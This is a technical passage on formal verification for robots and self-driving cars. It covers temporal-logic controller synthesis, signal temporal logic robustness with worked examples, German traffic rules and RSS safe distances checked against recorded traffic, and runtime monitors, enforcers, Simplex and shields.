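Engineers can also start with a formula and have a program construct a controller that satisfies it, which is called synthesis. Georgios Fainekos, Hadas Kress-Gazit and George Pappas showed a simple form of it in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (2005). They divided a map into small regions and used a model checker to try to prove that the robot could never complete its mission. If the mission was possible, the checker returned a counterexample, which was a route that completed it.

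A fixed route is no use if the robot has to respond to what it meets. In later work, the three researchers treated the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. At each turn the environment chooses what the sensors detect, and then the robot chooses its move. The specification has the form:

assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the robot

The synthesis program searches for a strategy that makes this true whatever the environment does. If there isn't one, it reports that no such controller exists. For unrestricted LTL, the search time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore used a restricted form called general reactivity (1), or GR(1). It allows rules about the starting state, rules about each step, and goals that the robot must reach repeatedly, and the search time grows only polynomially with the number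 of states. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists uses of synthesis and related tools for a driverless car in a city, search and rescue, and firefighting.

The method needs a map divided into a limited number of regions, a lower-level controller that can reliably drive the robot from one region to the next, and assumptions about the environment. Suppose the delivery robot must never share a narrow corridor with a person and must keep visiting the ward. No controller can guarantee both if people can walk into the corridor at any time. The engineer therefore assumes that people in the corridor always leave eventually, and that nobody enters while the robot is inside. With these assumptions, the synthesis program can produce a controller that waits at the entrance until the corridor is clear and then drives through.

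If a child runs into the corridor while the robot is there, the assumption is false, so the whole specification is true whatever the robot does next. The controller may have no instruction for this situation. It may also satisfy the formula by making an assumption false itself, for instance by parking across a doorway so that the people inside can never leave. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's first right-of-way formula had a similar fault. Engineers can reduce the danger by adding a default action such as stopping, but they have to choose it separately because the original formula doesn't require one.

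### Right reasons, wrong facts

Under any of these proofs, a program can follow its beliefs and its policy perfectly and still hurt someone, because the beliefs may be false, as with the robots that served the poisoned milk in *The Naked Sun*, or the policy may be bad.

Fisher and Dennis accept the point about beliefs. They say they verify what a system chooses to do given its beliefs, not its effect on the world. Bremner and colleagues say that although nobody can guarantee that a robot in an unpredictable world will never do wrong, a proof can establish that it acts "for the right reasons". Fisher and Dennis would prove properties of the decision-making program, test the sensors and motors, and simulate the whole system.

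This is a reasonable division of labour, and it resembles how people judge a human pilot, whom nobody expects to avoid every accident. After an accident, investigators who trust the proof can concentrate on the sensors, the simulator and the policy. But a proof about reasons doesn't by itself protect the person in the robot's path. That depends just as much on tests of the sensors, which can't cover every case.

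The objection about policy is harder to answer, and the 2013 aircraft paper accidentally illustrates it. Its text ranks a collision with an aircraft carrying people as the most serious outcome of the brake failure, and damage to the robot aircraft as the least serious. A code listing for the same case reverses these ranks. This is presumably a slip, and it doesn't affect the proof, which concerned the head-on intruder. But a program that applied the paper's definition to the listed ranks would drive into the other aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the least bad plan under its policy.

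*Specifying Agent Ethics* describes a subtler failure from Dennis and Fisher's own work. A smart-home program followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a bad effect may never be the means to a good one. If a fire broke out in the dark, the program was supposed to turn on the lights and get people out. Having the lights on scored −1 because it used electricity, and getting people to safety scored +10. The total was positive, but people needed the lights to see their way out, so the program ruled out the evacuation because a bad effect was the means to a good one.

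Dennis and Fisher concluded that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a policy, because they may not foresee its consequences. They recommend a second kind of proof, in which people describe a situation, agree on the right answer and use the model checker to confirm that the program gives it. For the smart home, the property was that a fire always leads to an evacuation, day or night. This tests the policy itself, but only in situations that somebody thinks to describe.

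*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also covers checking both the program and the policy, for machines that make ethical decisions by assessing risk. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement like "the danger is high" can be partly true. It cites the Andersons' "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's, as one earlier way to validate a machine's ethics.

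The researchers who built the smart home could not agree on how to repair it. An ethicist's verdict would not have settled the question, because the experts disagreed. Dennis and Fisher have since come to favour treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, rather than as a means to the evacuation.

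## Signal temporal logic: rules measured in metres and seconds

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed, distance and force. LTL can state that a robot is slow whenever a person is close, but someone has to define "slow" and "close" outside the formula, and its "eventually" sets no deadline. In STL, an engineer can write "at most 0.25 metres per second" and "within half a second" into the formula itself.

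*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) and a program that turns an STL formula into a monitor, which was tested on signals from simulations. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) calls STL a standard choice for machines whose state varies continuously. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists uses in self-driving cars, drones, electronics and robots that work alongside people.

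### Formulas with units and deadlines

A signal is a series of measurements over time. An STL predicate compares some function of the measurements with zero. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres, "a person is nearer than one metre" becomes 1.0 − *d* > 0. Formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three of LTL's temporal operators, which can now have time limits:

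- **Always:** □≤*b* *p* is true if *p* holds at every moment from now until *b* seconds from now.
- **Eventually:** ◇≤*b* *p* is true if *p* holds at some moment in that period.
- **Until:** *p* U≤*b* *q* is true if *q* holds at some moment in that period, and *p* holds from now until then.

The period can also start later than now. An operator without a limit covers the rest of the recording.

The LTL version of Asimov's inaction clause sets no time limit, so a rescue a year late would satisfy it. The formula □(person in danger → ◇≤5 person safe) fixes this by giving the robot five seconds. Both versions still count harm that the robot could not have prevented as a violation.

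STL formulas also have a robustness, a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number shows by how much. A program calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A predicate *h* > 0 | The value of *h* |
| ¬*p* | Minus the robustness of *p* |
| *p* ∧ *q* | The smaller of the two |
| *p* ∨ *q* | The larger of the two |
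| □≤*b* *p* | The lowest robustness of *p* in the period |
| ◇≤*b* *p* | The highest robustness of *p* in the period |
| *p* U≤*b* *q* | For each moment in the period, take the smaller of *q*'s robustness then and *p*'s lowest robustness up to then. The highest of these is the result |

The formula *p* → *q* means "not *p*, or *q*", so its robustness is either the robustness of *q* or the negative of the robustness of *p*, whichever is larger.

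Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, who had earlier used LTL to plan robots' routes, worked out this kind of scoring for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). They give the example of a rule that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals both satisfy the rule, but one only just does, and a little random noise makes it fail. A verdict of true or false would not show this difference. They proved that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness ε, every other signal that stays within ε of it at all times also satisfies the formula.

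### Half a second to slow down

Suppose that whenever a person is nearer than 1.0 metre, a robot's speed must fall to 0.25 metres per second or less within half a second. With *v* for the speed, the rule is:

□(*d* < 1.0 → ◇≤0.5 (*v* ≤ 0.25))

The robot records both signals every quarter of a second. At each sample the rule holds if the person is far enough away or the robot becomes slow enough in time, so its robustness there is the larger of two margins. The distance margin is *d* − 1.0. The speed margin is the highest value of 0.25 − *v* among the current sample and the next two. (All the measurements are invented.)

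| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance margin | Speed margin | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.35 | +0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.15 | +0.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.05 | **+0.05** |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | incomplete | |
| 1.50 | 1.2 | 0.1 | +0.2 | incomplete | |

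The last two samples have no complete half-second after them, so the calculation leaves them out. "Always" takes the lowest of the remaining values, which is +0.05, so the robot narrowly kept the rule.

If the robot stays at 0.4 metres per second for one extra sample before slowing further, its speeds are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At 0.50 seconds the speed margin is −0.15, because the robot's speed doesn't drop below 0.4 in the next half-second. The distance margin is still −0.1. This is the larger of the two margins, so it is the value for that time, and it is the lowest value in the new table. The robustness is therefore −0.1, and the robot has broken the rule.

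The +0.05 score is in metres per second, while the −0.1 score is in metres. In the second run, the robot was 0.15 metres per second too fast, but the score reflects the person being 0.1 metres too close, because moving the person back that far would also have satisfied the rule. If the engineer had measured distance in centimetres, the distance margin would have been −10 and the score −0.15. Changing the units never turns a pass into a failure, but it can change which of two failures looks worse, so anyone comparing scores has to decide what difference in speed should count the same as a one-metre difference in distance.

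Fainekos and Pappas's theorem still makes the positive score useful. If the distance sensor was off by less than 0.05 metres and the speed sensor by less than 0.05 metres per second, the real robot also kept the rule at the sampled moments. The score shows how large the measurement errors can be without changing the verdict, which partly answers whether sensors can supply a rule's terms. The score doesn't help if the robot fails to detect the person at all. *Scene Flow Specifications* describes the larger problem as a gap between what sensors produce, such as pixels, and the people and vehicles that safety rules mention.

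The score also covers only the moments when the robot took a measurement. Fainekos and Pappas showed that a result computed from samples also holds between them if the robot samples often enough and the signal can't change by more than the robustness from one sample to the next. Here the speed changes by up to 0.2 between samples, which is more than the robustness of 0.05, so the robot would need to sample more often.

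A robot can also be close to missing a deadline. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler's *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (2010) defined robustness in time as well as in space. In the first run, the person came within a metre at 0.50 seconds and the robot first became slow enough at the 1.00-second deadline, with no time to spare.

The example also has a loophole. A robot whose speeds near a person repeated the pattern 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 would satisfy the formula, since every half-second includes a slow sample. A rule that Maler and Nickovic give as an example avoids this by requiring a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. The engineer could similarly write ◇≤0.5 □≤1 (*v* ≤ 0.25), which requires the robot to slow down within half a second and then stay slow for a full second. Its speed could no longer jump back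 up while the person was near.

### German traffic law in temporal logic

Road traffic has become the main test for rules of this kind, because the law already exists and researchers have recordings of thousands of drivers who obeyed or broke it. Translating the law into formal rules is still hard. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) points out that the law uses vague phrases such as "maintaining safe distance", while a self-driving car's behaviour consists of positions, velocities and accelerations.

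Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated the main rules for German motorways. For the safe-distance rule, their method works like this:

1. **Collect the law.** The rule comes from the German Road Traffic Regulation and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. For other rules they also used a legal commentary.
2. **Restate it precisely in ordinary language**, so that lawyers can check it. A car must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance.
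3. **Define the predicates.** These include "in the same lane", "in front of", "cuts in" and "keeps a safe distance". Each has its own mathematical definition.
4. **Write the formula.** Always, if another vehicle is in front in the same lane and has not cut in during the last three seconds, the car keeps a safe distance.

They used metric temporal logic, which has deadlines like STL but treats its predicates as only true or false. The numbers are inside the predicate definitions, and the result is a verdict with no robustness value.

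The rules were checked on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. Most came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Only 62.92% of the vehicles kept a safe distance, and 77.92% kept to the speed limit. About 95% did not brake unnecessarily, and over 99% neither held up traffic nor overtook illegally on the right. All of them obeyed the rules against stopping and reversing and the rule about clearing a lane for emergency vehicles, but the recordings contained no situations that tested these rules.

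36.56% of vehicles obeyed every rule. Adding up the percentages for each rule shows that fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one, so most drivers who followed too closely were not speeding. A self-driving car that obeyed all the rules would behave differently from most of the drivers around it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that it need not disrupt traffic, because it reacts faster than a person and so can follow safely at a shorter distance.

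*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the work to junctions. In recordings of two real junctions, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule, which means compliance was lower among those that did pass one. Vehicles that broke the rule typically rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just after it. The rules also covered traffic lights, priority and left turns, but left out pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car is most likely to injure.

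### How far behind is far enough?

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated into deontic logic, started from physics instead of traffic law. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted to guarantee safe decisions without relying on test driving. People cause a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every software change.

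No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS therefore aims at a car that never causes one. It interprets the "duty of care" in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way when others have not given it, and it must be careful where it can't see well. The fifth rule requires a car to avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. This resembles Asimov's inaction clause, which doesn't have that limit.

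The first rule requires a formula for the safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The formula also needs four assumptions: the rear car's response time *ρ*, its highest acceleration *a* during that time, the braking *b* that it will at least achieve afterwards, and the hardest braking *B* to expect from the front car. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), *ρ* is 1 second, *a* is 3, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case:

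1. The front car brakes as hard as it can. It travels *u*²/2*B* = 400/16 = 25 metres before it stops.
2. The rear car is still accelerating during its response time. It travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² = 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 metres per second.
3. The rear car then brakes as gently as the assumptions allow. It travels (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* = 529/8 ≈ 66.1 metres before it stops.
4. The gap at the start has to cover the difference, 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 62.6 metres.

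In one line, the safe distance is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this is negative. It is enough to compare the places where the cars stop. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal the front car is the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

RSS allows the gap to fall below this distance, perhaps because another car cuts in, but the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start until the gap is safe.

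Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always does this never hits the one in front. The cars start at a safe distance and can collide only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop, so either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time this happens. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B* or reverses. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the result as a mathematical theorem that following the rules avoids collisions.

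The proof covers one pair of cars at a time, which keeps the calculation fast in heavy traffic. A car works out the limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest one. This works because the limits cannot conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

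### RSS on recorded traffic

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, wrote the rules on distances ahead and to the side in STL. Their formulas use a "release" operator, *p* R *q*, which means that *q* must hold until *p* becomes true. Let *S* stand for "the gap is larger than the safe distance". With their notation simplified, the rule for following another car is:

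□((*S* ∧ ○¬*S*) → ○(*S* R<*ρ* *gentle* ∧ *S* R≥*ρ* *braking*))

Whenever a safe gap becomes unsafe at the next sample, the rear car must accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time (*gentle*) and brake at *b* or harder after that (*braking*), until the gap is safe again. Both conditions also require the front car to brake no harder than *B*, so a violation may be the front car's fault.

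In one recording, a car changed lanes in front of another, leaving about 20 metres between them. The gap became safe for a moment and then unsafe again. The rear car had half a second to respond, but it never braked as hard as the required 4 metres per second squared. The robustness score was −7.00, which the monitoring tool traced to the braking condition at 6.4 seconds. Since −4 − 3 = −7, the rear car must have been accelerating at about 3 metres per second squared at that moment.

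Hekmatnejad and colleagues noticed that mixed units affect their scores too, because a violation in metres per second squared is compared with one in metres. They suggested converting every predicate into a distance, which is possible when all the signals have the same sampling rate. The tool also reports which predicate determined the score, which is probably more useful than the score itself to someone repairing a controller.

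Across 29 recorded motorway scenarios, about 5.9% of the monitored cases broke the rules. This figure undercounts tailgating because the formula applies only when a safe gap becomes unsafe, so a driver who was too close at the start of a recording and stayed there could not violate it. Adding a rule for cars that were already in danger at the start raised the figure to 12.3%. Checking was fast, averaging 21 milliseconds per run of the monitor.

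These results are compatible with the German recordings, in which 37% of vehicles failed to keep a safe distance, because the German rule is about the distance itself and RSS is about what a driver does after the distance becomes unsafe.

### Searching for failures and avoiding them

Robustness makes it easier to find failures in simulation. A test program simulates a traffic scene and calculates the rule's robustness score. It then changes the scene, for instance by making another car brake earlier, giving priority to changes that lower the score. If the score becomes negative, the program has found a case in which the car breaks the rule. A true-or-false verdict could not guide this search, because it would not show which passes were closer to failure. In the worked example, a score of +0.05 shows that a small delay in braking might cause a violation.

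The rule also has to distinguish the tested car's failures from those of other drivers. If the program can control every vehicle in the scene, it can always cause a crash by driving one of them into the tested car. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) describes a method that restricts the other cars as little as possible and applies RSS only to the tested car. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to define the dangerous scenes in an international testing standard.

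A search that finds no violation doesn't prove there is none, and its result depends on how accurate the simulator is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that a simulator may be accurate for one version of the driving software and wrong for the next. If the new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulated drivers may not react to it as real ones would.

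A robot can also use robustness to choose its movements. It predicts several options, calculates the robustness score of each and rejects those that would break the rule. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines STL with a method that simulates many random variations of a plan and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggested using the score as feedback for a learning controller, with a penalty when it is negative. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies machine learning to following traffic rules, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys this kind of work.

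Maximising robustness alone would be a mistake, because a robot near a person gets its best speed margin by standing still and so would never get past anybody in a corridor. It is better to require a small positive margin and choose the fastest route that has it. Sometimes no movement satisfies every rule, and the robot has to decide which to break. The lowest score is a poor guide here because it mixes units and reflects only the worst moment, so breaking a rule by 0.1 once gives the same score as breaking it by 0.1 a hundred times. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks the rules instead.

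STL gets only the lowest grade for use on real robots because the traffic studies used recordings of human drivers, made without the cars' own sensors. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose such recordings because data from self-driving cars usually lack reliable positions for the other vehicles. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff planned to test their rules in a self-driving car in real traffic, but had not yet done so in 2022. The ideas behind RSS have gone further than STL, since the standard IEEE 2846 covers what a self-driving car may assume about other road users.

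### Who chooses the numbers?

The German stop sign means that a driver "must stop and give way". Its formula requires the car to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line, where speeds up to 0.1 metres per second count as standing still. None of these numbers is in the wording of the sign. In the motorway rules, "congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane at 10 km/h or less, and "slightly" faster than the traffic on the left means less than 20 km/h faster. Maierhofer and colleagues list these values as "user-defined parameters".

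The choice of values can matter more than the logic. For its safe distance, the motorway study assumed that a self-driving car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, while the car in front brakes at 10.5. At 20 metres per second, this gives a safe distance of about 7 metres. The RSS example gave 62.6 metres at the same speed, about nine times as much, although both studies defined a distance at which a car can avoid hitting the one in front and used nearly the same formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were by varying the response time and the limits on acceleration and braking in one busy scene. The number of violations ranged from 20 to 902, although the driving was the same each time.

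Technical analysis alone can't settle the values. A higher *B* makes the rear car safe in more situations but requires it to leave a longer gap. With no limit on *B*, the rear car would have to treat the car in front as a stationary object, and the safe distance in the example would grow to 87.6 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this because traffic could not flow normally. They accepted some risk in return for a useful car and argued that regulators should set the values, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues agreed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas similarly call RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving a social matter, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. German law doesn't settle the matter either because, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff note, RSS isn't based on any country's law.

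Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, a reason that applies less to self-driving cars because they record the evidence. People can also dispute an explicit number before there is an accident. Under a duty of "reasonable care", a driver may find out only in court what was reasonable. If a manufacturer publishes *b* = 4, anybody can ask whether its car can brake that hard on a wet road, calculate the distance for a lower value and demand a change.

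This reply is strong for following distances, where everyone agrees that the aim is to avoid hitting the car in front, but weaker for the First Law. People who argue about whether a robot near a person should move at 0.25 or 0.2 metres per second are already assuming that speed is a good proxy for injury. A robot that pushed scissors into somebody's hand at 0.1 metres per second would injure them while staying 0.15 metres per second under the 0.25 limit.

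## Runtime monitors: checking the robot while it runs

A runtime monitor checks the actual robot while it works. The traffic studies applied temporal logic to recordings of finished drives, and the Care-O-bot proofs covered a model of its house. However, a monitor examines only one run and has to give its verdict before that run is over.

Such checks matter more for robots that learn. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment aren't enough for agents that revise their beliefs and goals as they work, because nobody can predict everything they will encounter. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes runtime verification, the general name for checking a system while it runs, as the only formal technique that can run during deployment.

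### Three verdicts

An LTL formula is true or false of an endless run, but a monitor has only the part that has happened so far. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as a function that takes this finite part and returns one of three verdicts:

- **True** if every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- **False** if every possible continuation violates it.
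- **Not yet known** if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that once a monitor gives a verdict of true or false, nothing that happens later can change it.

For some rules, a final verdict never comes. Here are four rules for the robot that delivers medicine:

| Rule | Can the monitor return true? | Can it return false? |
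|---|---|---|
| Whenever a person is close, the robot moves slowly | Never | Yes |
| The robot makes at least one delivery | Yes | Never |
| Whenever the robot is loaded, it eventually delivers | Never | Never |
| Whenever the robot is loaded, it delivers within ten minutes | Never | Yes |

The speed rule is a safety rule, so the monitor returns false after one fast movement near a person. It can never return true, because the robot might still speed later. The rule that a loaded robot eventually delivers is a liveness rule, so no finite run can break it. The monitor can't return true for this rule either, because a robot that has delivered every load so far might never deliver the next one.

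Logicians call a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle whether the rule is kept or broken. The delivery rule without a deadline isn't monitorable, and neither is the rule that a drone reaches its destination and leaves it infinitely often, an example from *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019). *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) splits "not yet known" into "currently true" and "currently false". The delivery rule is currently false while the medicine is on board and currently true once the robot has delivered it. That status would be useful on a screen at the nurses' station, but it doesn't settle whether the robot has broken the rule.

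The LTL version of Asimov's inaction clause, □(person in danger → ◇person safe), has the same form as the delivery rule, so a monitor could never report that a robot had broken it. Adding a five-second limit makes the clause monitorable, but the monitor returns false only after the person has been in danger for five seconds, which may be too late.

### From a formula to a program

Engineers can generate a monitor from a formula automatically. In the standard method, which *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) recalls, the result is a machine with a finite number of internal states. It reads each new state of the robot, moves to its own next state and outputs a verdict. The construction goes like this:

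1. Translate the rule and its negation into two automata, which are machines that accept the endless runs satisfying each formula.
2. In each automaton, find the internal states from which it can no longer accept any run.
3. Follow both automata as the robot moves. If the rule's automaton can't accept any continuation, the verdict is false. If the negation's automaton can't, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is not yet known.
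4. Combine the two into one machine and merge any internal states that behave alike.

For the bump rule, □(bump → ○(stopped U reset)), three internal states are enough:

| Monitor's state | What it reads | Monitor's next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No bump | Normal | Not yet known |
| Normal | A bump | Waiting | Not yet known |
| Waiting | Stopped, no reset | Waiting | Not yet known |
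| Waiting | A reset, no new bump | Normal | Not yet known |
| Waiting | Moving, no reset | Violated | False |
| Violated | Anything | Violated | False |

This monitor detects when a robot drives off after a collision. The formula also requires someone to reset the robot, but the monitor never reports a missing reset. The monitor stores only its own current state, however long the robot runs, so it avoids the huge searches that model checking needs.

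Another common method, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each step so that it covers only what remains to be satisfied. After a bump, the new formula is "stay stopped until a reset, and keep the original rule". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) formalised this method and proved it correct for finite runs.

Rules with deadlines add a delay of their own. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that computes the robustness of STL formulas during operation. The tool turns a rule about the near future into one about the recent past and evaluates it when the time limit expires. "If a person is nearer than a metre, the robot slows down within half a second" becomes "if a person was nearer than a metre half a second ago, the robot has been slow at some moment since". Even the slowest version of the tool took about half a millisecond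 per measurement, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the rule's time limit to expire.

### Reading a robot's messages

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes send each other messages. The ROSMonitoring tool places a monitor between the sender and the receiver. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the monitor passes each message to a separate program called an oracle, which contains the rule and returns a verdict. The monitor can be set either to let every message through and publish a warning after a violation, or to withhold messages that violate the rule.

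Messages can reach a monitor in the wrong order. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested the tool on battery software for a firefighting drone, in which one node published the battery's percentage and another classified it as healthy, low or critical. The classification often reached the monitor before the percentage it referred to, so the monitor reported violations that hadn't happened.

They fixed this by holding messages back until every channel had one waiting, then releasing the oldest. All the verdicts were then correct. But one channel carried a message only when the battery's status changed, so after the first such message the monitor held up the others until the charge fell to 40%. That delay is tolerable for the drone's indicator lights but not for a collision warning.

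### Monitors, enforcers, Simplex and shields

People sometimes use "monitor" for four devices that respond to danger differently.

| Device | What it changes | What engineers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Nothing, because it only reports | Whoever receives the report |
| Enforcer | A single action or message | The correction |
| Simplex architecture | The whole controller | The moment of switching and the backup controller |
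| Shield | The choices open to a learning agent | The model that predicts which choices are safe |

NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project used a monitor in the strict sense. Under the plan in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), the monitor alerts the operator of a pilotless aircraft to a violation, and the operator then has to return the aircraft to a safe state.

The ethical governor for military robots was an enforcer, because it could block a proposed attack. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a more general enforcer for long tasks such as driving across a room, and tested it on a simulated wheeled Husky robot with an arm. Its rules allowed the robot to start driving only with the arm folded or in a carrying position, and rejected any new request to move the arm or open the gripper while the robot drove. Without the enforcer, a request to open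 the gripper two metres into a five-metre trip made the robot drop its box. With the enforcer, the gripper stayed shut and the robot kept driving.

An enforcer has to send a cancellation to stop a task already under way. If it only withholds a progress report, the robot carries on and whoever requested the task doesn't receive the report. The rules for the Husky also allow the arm to unfold while the robot is moving. This happens if someone orders the arm to unfold and then orders the robot to drive before the arm has visibly moved, because both requests satisfy the rules.

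The added delay depends on the task. For a trivial arithmetic task, checking added between about 5 and 17 milliseconds per action, even with an oracle that approved everything. This made a typical test run take 6.5 times as long, but the same delay would hardly matter for a one-minute drive.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complicated controller runs until a monitor, called the decision program, switches to the simple one. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this general approach as a way to use unverified components safely. The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent a safety violation. Suppose a robot moves at up to 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and must stay a metre from a person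 who is standing still. At top speed, it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch when the person is 1.35 metres away.

A shield restricts the actions a learning agent can choose. To build one, engineers treat the robot and its surroundings as a game, as they do when synthesising a controller from LTL. They compute the states from which the robot can keep the rule whatever people do. In each state, the shield removes every action that could lead out of these safe states. If somebody is in a narrow corridor, for example, it removes "drive in" and leaves "wait" and "turn back". The agent can then learn by trial and error among the remaining actions. If the model is wrong about what people can do, the robot may reach a state where no safe action is left.

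Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead, a number *h* that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robot may use only commands that satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, where *α* is a positive constant. The speed at which the robot may approach the edge of the safe set therefore falls as it gets closer, reaching zero at the edge. For example, to keep a robot at least a metre from somebody standing still, *h* can be the distance in metres minus one, and *α* can be 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second from three metres away, at up to 0.25 from one and a half metres, and not at all from one metre. A program picks the permitted command closest to the ordinary controller's command. The robot stays in the safe set as long as a permitted command exists. If the person walks towards the robot, it may have to back away at the same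 speed, which it can't do with a wall behind it.

### Monitors on real machines

Copilot, a language that NASA researchers and others developed for writing monitors, treats each sensor as a stream of values. An engineer writes a condition, such as "the average of the last five temperatures is below 18 degrees", and a compiler turns it into a C program that uses a fixed amount of memory. A mistake in the compiler could make the monitor check the wrong thing, so Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves that each C program matches its condition. The tool exposed several bugs, including a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. NASA's Langley Research Center flew Copilot monitors on drones, where the monitors gave warning before dangerous changes of flight mode, such as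 a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

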